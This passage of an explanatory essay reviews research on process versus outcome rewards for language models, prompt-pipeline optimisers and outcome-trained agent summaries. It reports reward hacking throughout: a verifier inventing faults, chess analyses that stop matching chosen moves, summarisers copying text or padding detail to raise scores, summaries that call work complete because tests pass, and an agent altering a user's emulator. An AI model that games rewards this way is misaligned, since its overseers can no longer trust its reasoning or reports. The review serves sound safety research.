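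The step-trained reward model scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of 0.60, and lowering one of them to 30% cuts the score to 0.19. The outcome-trained model scored the whole solution at once. For each test problem, each model chose the solution it scored highest from many candidates. The step-trained model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, and it did better than the outcome-trained model at every number of candidates. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates per question, the step-trained model chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

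These two reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using the large step-trained model in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. They attribute this to credit assignment, because an outcome label on a wrong solution indicates only that it contains a mistake, while step labels identify where the first one is. Their results also fit the earlier DeepMind finding, since a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels.

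Final answers also had some influence on the step labels. The labellers could see the correct answer, and the researchers mostly showed them convincing solutions that reached a wrong one.

Safer training methods often reduce performance, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described the tax as negative, at least in mathematics, because the method that rewards human-endorsed steps also got more answers right. If that held generally, the incentive to train on outcomes that Ought predicted would be weaker. But Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the solutions on the reward models' scores. They compared how well the reward models picked among finished solutions, so their result doesn't show how a solver's steps would change if it were trained against one.

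### What final-answer rewards do to the steps now

Since then, developers have mostly trained solvers on final answers that a program can check. *VeriGate* (2026) gives the usual reasons. A good checker is reliable and hard to cheat, whereas a step-level reward model is learned and has biases that a solver can exploit. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that step rewards can encourage needlessly long reasoning.

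Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that, within a year, training with final-answer rewards took models from poor scores to the ceiling of competitions such as AIME, which grade only the final answer. The same models still often wrote invalid proofs, and accepted incorrect proofs even when the flaws were obvious.

To fix this, they rewarded the reasoning itself. They trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and an expert's. The original problem recurred, since a verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults. They therefore trained another model to check whether the faults were real. When this model's score was included in the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof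 scores remained as accurate as before.

The proof-writer also had to assess its own proof. Its reward, apart from a check on format, was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its self-score × quality of its self-assessment)

A proof-writer that produces a worthless proof earns a reward of 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless and soundly explains why, but nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but Shao and colleagues did not report how much each part of the reward contributed to this result.

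Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, measured the damage to reasoning steps more directly, using chess. They taught models to analyse positions in a fixed format, naming candidate moves and estimating a win rate for each. They then rewarded one version only for the quality of its chosen move, and another also for each claim in its analysis that a chess engine or the rules could confirm. They call the second approach verifiable process supervision.

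| Model and training | Found the best move | Error in claimed win rates | Chose the move its own analysis rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, format only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome reward | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome and claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, format only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outcome reward | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
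| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outcome and claims | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Outcome training more than doubled the rate of best moves for both models, but the moves no longer followed from the analysis. After this training, the Llama-based model contradicted its own win rates in more than two thirds of positions. The *HiPER* run that stopped following its required format also kept getting good results.

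A smaller test on GSM8K with Qwen3-0.6B gave a milder version of this pattern. Outcome training raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of solutions whose final answer matched the reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. The share of correct calculations within the steps rose slightly, from 63.8% to 65.8%. Also rewarding correct claims gave similar accuracy (76.3%), with 90.5% of calculations correct and 88.9% of answers matching the reasoning.

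Verifiable process supervision makes steps more accurate without making the training myopic. The program adds the scores for the claims to the score for the move and rewards the whole response with the total, so each claim still receives credit for the final result. A wrong claim that helped the model choose a good move would lower the claim score but could raise the move score by more. In the note-taker example, this corresponds to raising the local score of honest notes. The step-by-step version in the DeepMind experiments instead set the weight on the outcome to zero.

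Outcome training can also make a model better at checking steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge other models' solutions. The model wrote out its reasoning, labelled each step of the solution right or wrong, and gave a verdict on the whole solution, but only the verdict earned reward. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, the score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on 3,200 solutions.

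They explain this with a lower bound, measured in bits:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(error) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is how much the written reasoning Z reveals about which steps are right (Y), beyond what the model took in on first reading (R). H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the correct verdict D after that reading. H(error) is the uncertainty about whether the model's verdict is wrong, given its error rate. H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about D that would remain if every step's label were also known. Suppose the two verdicts are equally likely after the first reading (1 bit), the model errs 5% of the time (0.29 bits), and the step labels nearly determine the verdict (0.1 bits). The reasoning must then carry at least 0.61 bits about which steps are right. If the model errs 20% of the time (0.72 bits) and the step labels leave more uncertainty about the verdict (0.4 bits), the bound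 is negative and guarantees nothing.

The experiments fit this account. On tasks for software agents, where a run can fail because an action is missing rather than wrong, the same model's score for locating the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly got better at verdicts, but its step labels improved briefly and then got worse, which suggests it had found a shortcut to the verdict. When Fan and colleagues removed the written reasoning from the instruction-following version of the 4-billion-parameter model, the gain in step checking fell from 13.9 points to 0.7.

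Fan and colleagues' model could get a higher reward by checking steps properly, whereas the chess models could find good moves without keeping their analysis accurate. A final-answer reward therefore keeps steps sound only to the extent that unsound steps lower the final score.

### Whether human-designed steps cap performance

Ngo's objection about Go moves applies to process supervision too, because people can reward only the steps they understand. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* summarises the general form of this argument, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods using more computation keep overtaking systems built on human expertise, as brute-force search did in chess. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where a program can optimise a layout against its measured size and power use, but judging each design decision would take detailed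 expert knowledge.

Ought replies that the objection doesn't apply to tasks without outcome data, such as long-range forecasting. It also argues that people need not design the steps, because the system can learn, as it goes, how to split a task into parts.

The proof verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* shows that judgements of reasoning can use more computation too. For hard proofs, Shao and colleagues ran many separate checks and used other runs to confirm the faults found. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling altogether, and the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements. This is good evidence against a cap set by the supply of expert labels, but weaker evidence against a cap set by human understanding, because the experts could still read and check these proofs.

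Reppert and colleagues were less confident about which approach would win than Ought had been in its earlier essay. They expected outcome training to "eventually crush" process supervision on performance unless developers built much better tools for it, and they hoped that language models would one day write and debug the decompositions themselves. If developers trained such a model on the accuracy of the final answers, its subquestions could drift as the chess analyses did. Someone would still have to check that each subquestion meant what it appeared to mean.

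## Language-model pipelines tuned on one final metric

Reppert and colleagues improved Elicit by hand, reading the record of each run until they found the question that had failed. Several software tools now automate this work. A developer writes a pipeline of language-model calls and supplies examples and a program that scores the final output. The tool then rewrites the prompts or adjusts the weights to raise that score.

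A common test case is HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One pipeline for it searches with the original question, summarises the results, writes a second search query, summarises again and answers. The score depends only on the answer, so the tuning tools have to infer what the first summary should have contained.

### Searching for better prompts

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024) describes tuning these pipelines as a credit assignment problem, because developers have labels only for the task as a whole. One of its methods assumes that every instruction contributed equally. If a pipeline of four calls scores 70%, the method records a score of 70% for each instruction, and a language model reads these records before proposing new instructions. A poor instruction can therefore get a high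 score because the other three were good.

DSPy, a framework for writing such pipelines, includes an optimiser called MIPROv2 that searches over combinations of prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe how it works:

1. For each call, collect candidate instructions and candidate sets of worked examples. The examples come from successful runs of the pipeline.
2. Choose a combination, run the pipeline and record the final score.
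3. Update a statistical model of which choices go with high scores, and use it to choose the next combination.
4. Validate the most promising combinations and keep the best.

With 18 candidate instructions and 18 candidate sets of examples for each of four calls, there are about 11 billion combinations. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, MIPROv2 used at most 6,926 pipeline runs on any task. The search selects prompts by their results, as an outer loop does. The worked examples also carry information about the outcome, because a summary that happened to precede a right answer becomes an example for later summaries, even if it was a poor one.

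GEPA, the optimiser that Agrawal and colleagues built, also asks a language model why a run went wrong:

1. Start a pool of candidates containing only the pipeline with simple prompts.
2. Pick a candidate at random from those that hold the best score on at least one validation example, favouring those that lead on many.
3. Run it on three training examples and record what each call received and wrote.
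4. Take one call, in rotation. Show a language model its prompt, the record, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, and ask for a better prompt.
5. Run the same three examples again. If the score improves, test the new candidate on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
6. When the budget runs out, return the candidate with the best average.

In the HotpotQA pipeline, the prompt for the second search query began as one sentence asking for a query based on the question and the first summary. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice, including that the first search often covers only one of the things the question asks about and that the second query must find whatever the final answer still lacks. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the query should name the region. The prompt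 for this earlier call now includes information about what the final answer needs, although GEPA computed no gradient and changed no weights.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the weights using the final score. The table gives results for the open model Qwen3 8B, with scores out of 100.

| Method | HotpotQA | Average of six tasks | Pipeline runs per task |
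|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 42.3 | 45.2 | – |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 48.9 | 24,000 |
| MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 47.8 | 2,270 to 6,926 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 54.9 | 1,839 to 7,051 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks and lost on competition mathematics. The two methods also received different information, so the comparison doesn't show that written feedback is better than a numeric score. On HotpotQA, GEPA's feedback listed the relevant documents that each stage still had to find. This supervises the search step by step, and it requires someone to know the right documents in advance.

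### Criticism passed backwards

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, pass written feedback from each call to the one before it, in imitation of backpropagation. With a note-taker and an answerer, the procedure would be:

1. The note-taker writes a note, and the answerer uses it to answer a question.
2. A language model evaluates the answer and criticises it, perhaps for giving the wrong year for a clinical trial.
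3. Another call reads the note, the answer and this criticism, and explains how to improve the note, perhaps by including dates.
4. Another call reads the note-taker's prompt, the note and the criticism of the note, and explains how to improve the prompt.
5. A last call rewrites the prompt accordingly.

Each criticism depends on the one after it, as in the chain rule of calculus:

criticism of note = LLM(note, answer, criticism of answer)

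criticism of prompt = LLM(prompt, note, criticism of note)

If several later calls use the same note, the method collects criticism from all of them. The backward pass needs at most one extra call for each connection in the pipeline.

TextGrad's "gradient" is only a metaphor, because nothing guarantees that following written advice will raise the score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume that current models can reason well about the individual parts of a system. *TextualVerifier* (2025) notes that TextGrad doesn't check this reasoning, and adds a step in which language models split the reasoning into steps, write variants and vote. The score rose from 68.2% to 70.4%, with about six extra model calls.

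Other groups' tests of how well TextGrad tunes whole pipelines gave conflicting results. On HotpotQA, *Optimas* reports that TextGrad lowered the score from 33.8 to 24.9, while Agrawal and colleagues report that it raised the score from 38.0 to 62.3. The first test chose prompts using 20 validation examples and the second used 300, and the models and pipelines also differed. Each group was comparing TextGrad with its own method.

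### A learned reward for each component

*Optimas* uses numbers instead of criticism. It trains a reward for every component, which scores that component's output given its input. The training data are pairs of outputs, made as follows for the note-taker:

1. Run the pipeline up to the note-taker and sample two notes.
2. Run the later components several times on each note and average the final scores.
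3. Label the note with the higher average as the better one.

The reward r then learns to rank the better note higher by minimising

−log σ(r(better note) − r(worse note))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). In the running example, note B (90% right answers) beats note A (50%), and the notes' local scores play no part.

The proof for this method assumes that the label favours an output with probability σ(α × its advantage in expected final score), where α measures how reliable the labels are. The best-fitting reward is then α times the expected final score, plus a constant, so maximising it gives the same component as maximising the final result with the other components held fixed. With α = 5, for example, note B's reward would exceed note A's by 5 × 0.4 = 2.

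A component's reward has to change as the other components change. In each round the method picks one component at random and improves it against its reward, using reinforcement learning to update weights and a search to update prompts. It keeps the change only if the whole system scores higher on 20 validation examples. It then makes new pairs and updates the rewards, because a changed answerer may do better with different notes.

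The reward needs only one component's input and output, so developers can score a new note without running the answerer, and can train each component separately by whichever method suits it. But the reward estimates the result of the whole system, and nobody has to approve of the reason a note scores well. The note-taker's training still counts as myopic, yet it learns to write note B just as it would if developers trained it on the outcome alone. The scheme is close to the frozen reader that brought back the hidden use of nationality in the loan task, except that it replaces the reader with a model that predicts the reader's success.

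*Optimas* outperformed the best competing method by an average of 11.9% in relative terms across five pipelines. Its HotpotQA score was 50.5, compared with 33.8 without tuning and 44.9 for DSPy's optimiser. Some of the other test sets were small. The gain in a coding pipeline, from 36.7% to 38.9%, amounts to between one and two of its 70 problems.

The learned rewards ranked pairs of outputs correctly 78% of the time. GPT-4o, asked to score the same outputs after reading 20 examples, ranked them correctly 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. This casts some doubt on using a language model's judgement to assign credit, though not directly on TextGrad or GEPA. GPT-4o had to predict which output would work, whereas those methods start from a run that the developers have already scored.

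### Training typed steps on successful runs

In *Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades* (TACs), Lin, Peng and colleagues (2026) train the weights of a whole workflow. In one TAC, a model turns a word problem into a list of reasoning steps, then turns those steps into an arithmetic expression, which ordinary code evaluates. Each learned step in a workflow has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights (about a million for Qwen3 8B) added to a shared, frozen model. Each step also has a type, which defines the format of its output, and the program rejects any output that doesn't fit.

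Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the workflow on a training question.
2. If the final answer is right, keep every intermediate output.
3. If it is wrong, give the unadapted model both the question and the correct answer, and ask it for intermediate steps that connect them. Keep these if the run then ends in the correct answer.
4. Train each adapter to reproduce its own step in the runs kept.

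Training uses numerical gradients, but they don't pass from one step to another. Lin and colleagues note that this closely resembles REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the note-taker begins by writing notes A and B equally often. Leaving out the second attempts, 64% of the runs with right answers will contain note B. If the note-taker learns to match that proportion, B's share will rise to 76% after the second round and 85% after the third. The developers never score the note, and the note-taker learns only to imitate its own notes that preceded right answers.

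The gains over DSPy's prompt optimisers were largest for small models and for tasks with structured inputs or outputs:

| Task | Model | Best DSPy result | TACs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on financial reports (FinQA) | Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 24.7% |
| FinQA | Gemma 2 27B | 12.7% | 34.0% |
| Reasoning about short stories (MuSR) | Gemma 7B | 36.5% | 62.6% |
| MuSR | Qwen3 8B | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| School mathematics in several languages | Gemma 2 27B | 81.9% | 82.2% |
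| The same, answering with an expression | Gemma 2 27B | 57.1% | 75.9% |

TACs used far more computation than DSPy, sampling 32 runs for each test question. Lin and colleagues therefore gave DSPy up to 20 times its original training budget and let it vote over as many as 500 answers, but its FinQA score with the 27-billion-parameter model never exceeded 14.3%. The table still compares tuning weights with tuning prompts, so it provides little evidence about the value of types. A better comparison is with an earlier method that trains the same model on its own successful reasoning without typed steps. On the mathematics problems, TACs scored 82.2% with the larger Gemma model and 27.3% with the smaller one, compared with 76.9% and 10.5% for the earlier method.

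### Whether the intermediate outputs held up

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* argues that any strategy the prompt optimiser GEPA learns has to appear in the prompt, so if hacking the reward raises the score, the prompt will probably contain plain-English advice to do so. The researchers ran GEPA on tasks with exploitable rewards. According to the abstract published by MATS, an AI safety research training programme, the resulting prompts clearly described the hacks, and deleting those passages before use made the model behave better and kept the legitimate gains. The researchers expect the same of pipelines with several model calls, but this experiment tuned only single system prompts.

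A readable prompt can have effects that its reader would not foresee. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA in reverse to find instructions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The winning prompt surrounded an ordinary rule about formatting the answer with trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10% because the model ended most of its responses with the placeholder text from the formatting rule instead of an answer, although the prompt contained no instruction to do so. An optimiser could in principle find a helpful phrase that works for an equally obscure reason.

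The record also covers only the prompts. Two calls to a model with frozen weights can coordinate only through their instructions or through tendencies the model already has, such as treating a warm tone as approval. TACs and the components that *Optimas* trains by reinforcement learning can store what they learn in their weights, which people can't read.

Few of these experiments checked whether intermediate outputs were correct by their own standards. Agrawal and colleagues come closest, because two of their final scores partly measure an intermediate output. Their fact-checking pipeline is scored on whether its searches found the right documents. Another pipeline rewrites a user's request to remove personal details before sending it to an outside model, and its score combines the quality of the reply with the amount of personal information leaked. GEPA raised that combined score from 80.8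 to 91.9 with Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues did not rate the summaries in any pipeline.

The five applications in *TextGrad* each improve a single object, such as a program, a prompt or a radiotherapy plan, so none has an early component whose output could drift. The other groups that ran TextGrad and MIPROv2 on pipelines reported only final scores.

*Optimas* has no measurements of this kind either, but it does describe one learned preference. A HotpotQA reward came to favour short outputs, and the tuned prompt then limited the length of the component's output. The final metric was F1, which compares the words in the answer with those in the correct one. If the correct answer is "Paris", the reply "The capital is Paris" has one matching word out of four and scores 0.4 instead of 1. *Optimas* presents the preference as evidence that its rewards are interpretable, and it is, but the preference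 came from the metric rather than the component's job. Short answers do no harm in a quiz, but a summariser with the same preference might drop a qualification that another reader needed.

Lin and colleagues measured only format. The share of the smaller Gemma model's outputs that failed to fit their type fell from 83.0% after the first pass through the data to 0.4% after the fourth. In one *HiPER* run, by contrast, the format almost disappeared while the success rate stayed high. A list of reasoning steps fits its type regardless of what the steps contain. The second attempts may even teach bad reasoning, because the model already has the answer when it writes those steps, and the only check is whether the final answer is correct. Lin and colleagues mention, but did not try, adding a check on meaning to a type, for example by accepting a dialogue only if a separate classifier classifies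 it as coherent.

Nobody seems to have tested whether one tuned component still works with a different later component. Agrawal and colleagues moved whole sets of prompts tuned with GEPA from one model to another. Prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Most of the gain therefore carried over to the second model, but the prompts were moved together, so the result doesn't show whether one of them would work with different later prompts.

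GEPA's optional merging step partly tests whether prompts tuned together come to depend on each other. When two lines of candidates have improved different calls, the step combines the improved prompts in one pipeline, so each prompt runs alongside one it did not evolve with. Merging raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 65.2 to 66.4 but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 54.9 to 52.4. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to the timing of the merges and the share of the budget spent on them. It could also have happened because the prompts had adapted to the ones they evolved with, and the final scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

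Lin and colleagues could run a cleaner test because each step in their workflows already has its own adapter. They could switch off the adapter for the answer-writing step and check whether the unadapted model can still use the reasoning steps, much as Farquhar and colleagues did with their loan summaries.

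## Agents that write summaries for their own later use

A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. Coding and research agents, which run commands, open files and read the output, may fill the window long before they finish a task. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* that even before the window is full, a long history makes the model slower and worse at following instructions. Many agents therefore use compaction. When the history reaches a set length, the model summarizes it and continues from the original task and the summary, sometimes with the last few actions kept in full.

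An agent's summariser has a short nominal task, which is to condense what has happened so far. But everything the agent does next depends on the summary, because the rest of the history is gone. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept one coding agent fixed and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. Depending on the summariser, the agent solved between 49.0% and 55.5% of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. It scored 5 percentage points higher with the best summariser than with its own summaries.

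### Composer

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, includes this step in the training of its coding model, Composer. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe the loop:

1. The model works on the task until its context reaches a set length.
2. The software inserts a request to summarise the current context.
3. The model thinks about what to keep and writes the summary.
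4. The model continues from the summary and a few facts about the state of the work, such as its plan and remaining tasks.

A training run can go through this loop several times, producing a chain of generations linked by summaries. Cursor applies the final reward to every token the model wrote in the chain. A summary therefore becomes more likely if the run succeeds and less likely if it fails, perhaps because the summary left out something important. Cassano and Rush describe no separate score for the summary.

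Cursor compared Composer's trained summaries with those produced by a carefully tuned prompt. That prompt was thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and the compacted contexts averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer needed little more than "Please summarize the conversation" and wrote about 1,000 tokens. On CursorBench, the company's internal set of coding tasks, the trained summaries cut the error from compaction by 50%. This presumably counts only the extra failures that compaction causes. If an agent failed 30% of tasks with unlimited context and 40% with compaction, halving the error would bring the failure rate to 35%.

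Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) repeats the claim that trained summaries consistently reduce error and use significantly fewer tokens, but omits the 50% and one-fifth figures. CursorBench is internal, so outsiders can't rerun the test.

Cassano and Rush published one summary in full, from a task in which Composer was building a version of the game *Doom* to run on an emulator that the user had supplied. Composer reduced more than 100,000 tokens of work to about 1,000, in a form that a programmer could follow. The summary lists what Composer had built, the errors it had fixed and the problems that remained for "the next assistant". Composer also noted that it had altered the user's emulator and that one of the changes could hide bugs. It therefore kept facts that made its work look worse, though this is a single example that the company chose.

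### One reward for a chain of summaries

Lu and colleagues worked out the training rule for a similar method, SUPO, which they later published at a conference as *Beyond the Context Window* (2026). Summaries divide a run into stretches. Each stretch begins with the task and the previous summary, and ends with a new summary or, in the last stretch, the answer. With mᵢ as the summary that ends stretch i, the policy gradient is the average over many runs of

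R × Σᵢ [ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | task, mᵢ₋₁, …) + ∇ log π(mᵢ | task, mᵢ₋₁, …) ]

R is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, aₜ is an action within the stretch, and the dots stand for what has happened since the last summary. The first term inside the brackets trains the actions and the second trains the summary. No gradient passes from one stretch to the next, so only the shared reward connects an early summary to the final answer, and existing software can treat each stretch as an ordinary training example.

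SUPO makes eight attempts at each task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, every token in those two runs gets a weight of +1.73 and every token in the other six gets −0.58. An excellent summary also gets −0.58 if the agent later fails for an unrelated reason. In *RECAP*, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) call this credit noisy because the effect of one summary depends on many later actions and perhaps on further summaries.

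A run that reaches its limit on steps or summaries without answering scores 0, however good its summaries were. Lu and colleagues leave such runs out of training. When they included them, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions, fell from 53% to 44%, and the agent largely stopped summarising.

The table compares SUPO with ordinary GRPO training, in which each run had to fit into one context window. The results for SWE-bench Verified come from the poster for *Beyond the Context Window*.

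| Task | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, SUPO | Total context per run, GRPO | Total context per run, SUPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym (solving problems by calling functions) | 44.5% | 47.7% | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 39.0% | 53.0% | 64,000 | 192,000 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 48.0% | 55.0% | 32,000 | 320,000 |

On the last two tasks, SUPO's agents could take in three and ten times as much text in total as GRPO's, which probably explains part of the gain. The totals were equal only on CodeGym, where SUPO solved four more of the 128 problems than GRPO did, using a 4,000-token window an eighth the size of GRPO's.

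### Keeping what the later steps need

Developers want a summariser to keep what later steps need. But a final reward would equally reinforce a summary that shaped those steps in ways a reader couldn't follow, as the loan summariser's summaries did through their tone.

There is fairly good evidence that training can teach agents to write summaries that prepare them for later steps. In one CodeGym problem from Lu and colleagues' paper, the agent has a list of students' heights and counts the pairs in which the later student is taller, checking one pair at a time. Before training, the agent recorded a count of 28 in its summary and wrote that some pairs remained, but not which ones. After training, it recorded a count of 41, the next pair to check, (5,7), and a reminder to submit the total at the end.

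The agent needed the count and the next pair in order to continue, and both are correct, since checking every pair in order up to (5,6) gives 41. But the trained summary also wrongly gives (4,6) as the last pair checked, which would make the count 38. Training on the final answer would not correct this mistake if the agent continued from (5,7). One example can't show how common such errors are, but outcome training in chess also improved moves without making the analysis behind them accurate.

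Li and colleagues tested more directly what rewarding the summaries contributes. They trained coding agents with compaction in two ways, one of which excluded the summary tokens from the training signal. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of command-line tasks for agents. In all the results below, the agents used compaction during testing.

| Model and test | Before training | Trained, summaries excluded | Trained, summaries included |
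|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 50.5% | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.5% | 12.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified | 59.8% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.3% | 21.7% | 26.2% |

Including the summaries in the reward helped every time, though the gains of less than 2 points on SWE-bench Verified are about as large as the variation between test runs. The larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, wrote shorter summaries as training went on when Li and colleagues excluded them from the reward, and longer, more detailed ones when they included them. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, now use the method in its training.

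Li and colleagues also checked whether the summaries were accurate, which few groups that tune pipelines had done. They gave another model, Claude Opus 5, the record of the earlier work and asked it to grade summaries from 79 tasks on a scale of 0 to 5. The agent trained with compaction averaged 3.52 and one trained without it averaged 3.30, a difference of 0.22 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.42). The gap was largest for preserving the task's requirements (4.00 against 3.67) and smallest for recording past failures and helping the agent continue (0.10 each). Because the two agents differed in their whole training and not only in the reward on summaries, this is modest evidence that outcome training makes summaries more faithful, but it does count against the worry that such training must make them less faithful.

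Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCompact*, let the agent decide when to summarise. They first trained it on runs in which a stronger model had corrected its summaries, when it made them and its next actions. They then rewarded it only for passing the task's tests. The agent solved 30.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks before training, 32.2% after the first stage and 39.6% after the second. They report that the second stage also improved how the agent used summaries, although the reward did not directly assess this. Their measures included how often a summary left out relevant information or a concrete next action.

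### Steering the later steps

Unwanted preparation could look ordinary in a coding agent. A recurring fault that Li and colleagues found in weaker summaries was declaring the work complete because the tests passed, even though the code broke an explicit requirement. If the final grader ran only those tests, such a summary would earn full reward and discourage the agent from returning to the requirement. Training would then reinforce an omission that no reader could spot without the deleted history.

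Jiang and colleagues provide a way to measure how much a summary changes what the agent does. Their system, RECAP, lets the agent continue from the summary, then computes what the same model would have done at each token if it still had the full history. The difference, which they call distortion, is

D = Σ KL( π(· | summary) ‖ π(· | full history) )

where the sum covers the tokens of the agent's later actions up to the next summary. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. Suppose that with the full history the agent would rerun the tests with probability 0.9 and submit its work with probability 0.1. A summary that shifts these to 0.85 and 0.15 adds about 0.01 to the distortion, while one that shifts them to 0.5 and 0.5 adds about 0.51.

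RECAP keeps the final reward, but also rewards summaries for low distortion and trains the agent to act after a summary as it would have with the full history. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model trained on the final reward alone reached 58.2% accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus and 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and RECAP raised these to 62.8% and 51.1%. Rewarding summaries for low distortion without training the later actions changed accuracy by only −1.5 and +1.1 points. Jiang and colleagues report accuracy, tool use and summary length, but not how much distortion the final reward alone had produced, so their results don't show whether training on that reward had led the model to write summaries that steer its later actions.

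Low distortion is also an imperfect measure of what developers want. Zhang and colleagues argue that old guesses and failed attempts distract an agent, and their agent solved fewer tasks when they ignored its requests to compact. RECAP would penalise a summary that helps by removing these distractions, because it changes later behaviour. RECAP would also miss any bad behaviour that occurs with both the summary and the full history.

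Other designs limit how much the final reward influences summaries, or make the summaries easier to check. *Glasseek* (2026), a method for training search agents, uses a separate call to write summaries and excludes its output from the training signal. *ECHO* (2026) replaces the free-form summary with records of selected past turns, each linked to the turn it came from. A person could check such a record against its source more easily than a single summary of a hundred turns.

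Cursor's report on Composer describes unplanned behaviour during training, but none in summaries. The model began to leave long chains of reasoning in comments and sometimes used only the terminal, and Cursor occasionally added rewards to discourage such habits. The best test for unplanned behaviour in summaries would be to give an outcome-trained agent's summaries to a copy of the same model without that training and compare the results, but nobody seems to have done this. Until someone does, a readable summary like the one for *Doom* is weak reassurance, since the loan summaries were readable as well.

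### Summaries for a separate reader

Training a summariser against a fixed model is an older idea. *The Summary Loop* (2021) rewarded summaries using frozen models of coverage and fluency, and needed several safeguards to stop the summariser learning "pathological writing strategies." Applied Compute's *Neural Cheat Sheets* (2026) describes a recent version by a company that trains models for businesses. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters read a long document, such as a short story or a patient's record, and wrote a summary as short as a twentieth of its length. A frozen base model then read only the summary, and the reward was

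log p(x | summary) − log p(x | baseline)

where x is a text that the reader should find more probable after reading the summary, and the baseline is either a reference summary or nothing at all.

In one version, the summariser was rewarded for how much its summary raised the log-probability of the original document. It learned to copy the document's opening, in one case the first 256 tokens of a medical record. Suppose a document has 5,000 tokens. Copying 256 of them might raise the log-probability of each by 3, for a score of 768, while a good summary that raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1 scores only 500. Applied Compute fixed this by limiting the gain from any single token. With a limit of 0.5, copying would score 128 and the good summary would still score 500.

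In another version, x was the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about the document. The summariser learned which questions were common and added vivid, unnecessary detail that made the reader more confident in answers it already had right. The reward rose, but accuracy on new documents did not. Raising the probability of an already correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the reward more than raising another correct answer from 0.35 to 0.5, even if only the second change made the reader choose correctly. This is a clear case of unwanted preparation, which Applied Compute noticed because it measured accuracy separately from the reward. It then rewarded accuracy directly, with a small, limited bonus for the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one.

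The resulting summaries were dense and abbreviated, so the company calls them cheat sheets. The one for a short story lists its theme, plot and society in fragments and ends with an interpretation of the title, which would help with a likely question. Some medical summaries were harder to follow. One lists a heart patient's drugs as "captopril, carvedilol, aspirin; no vincristine". A doctor couldn't tell whether someone had ruled out vincristine, a chemotherapy drug, or never considered it. The phrase may be there only because a question offered the drug as a wrong answer.

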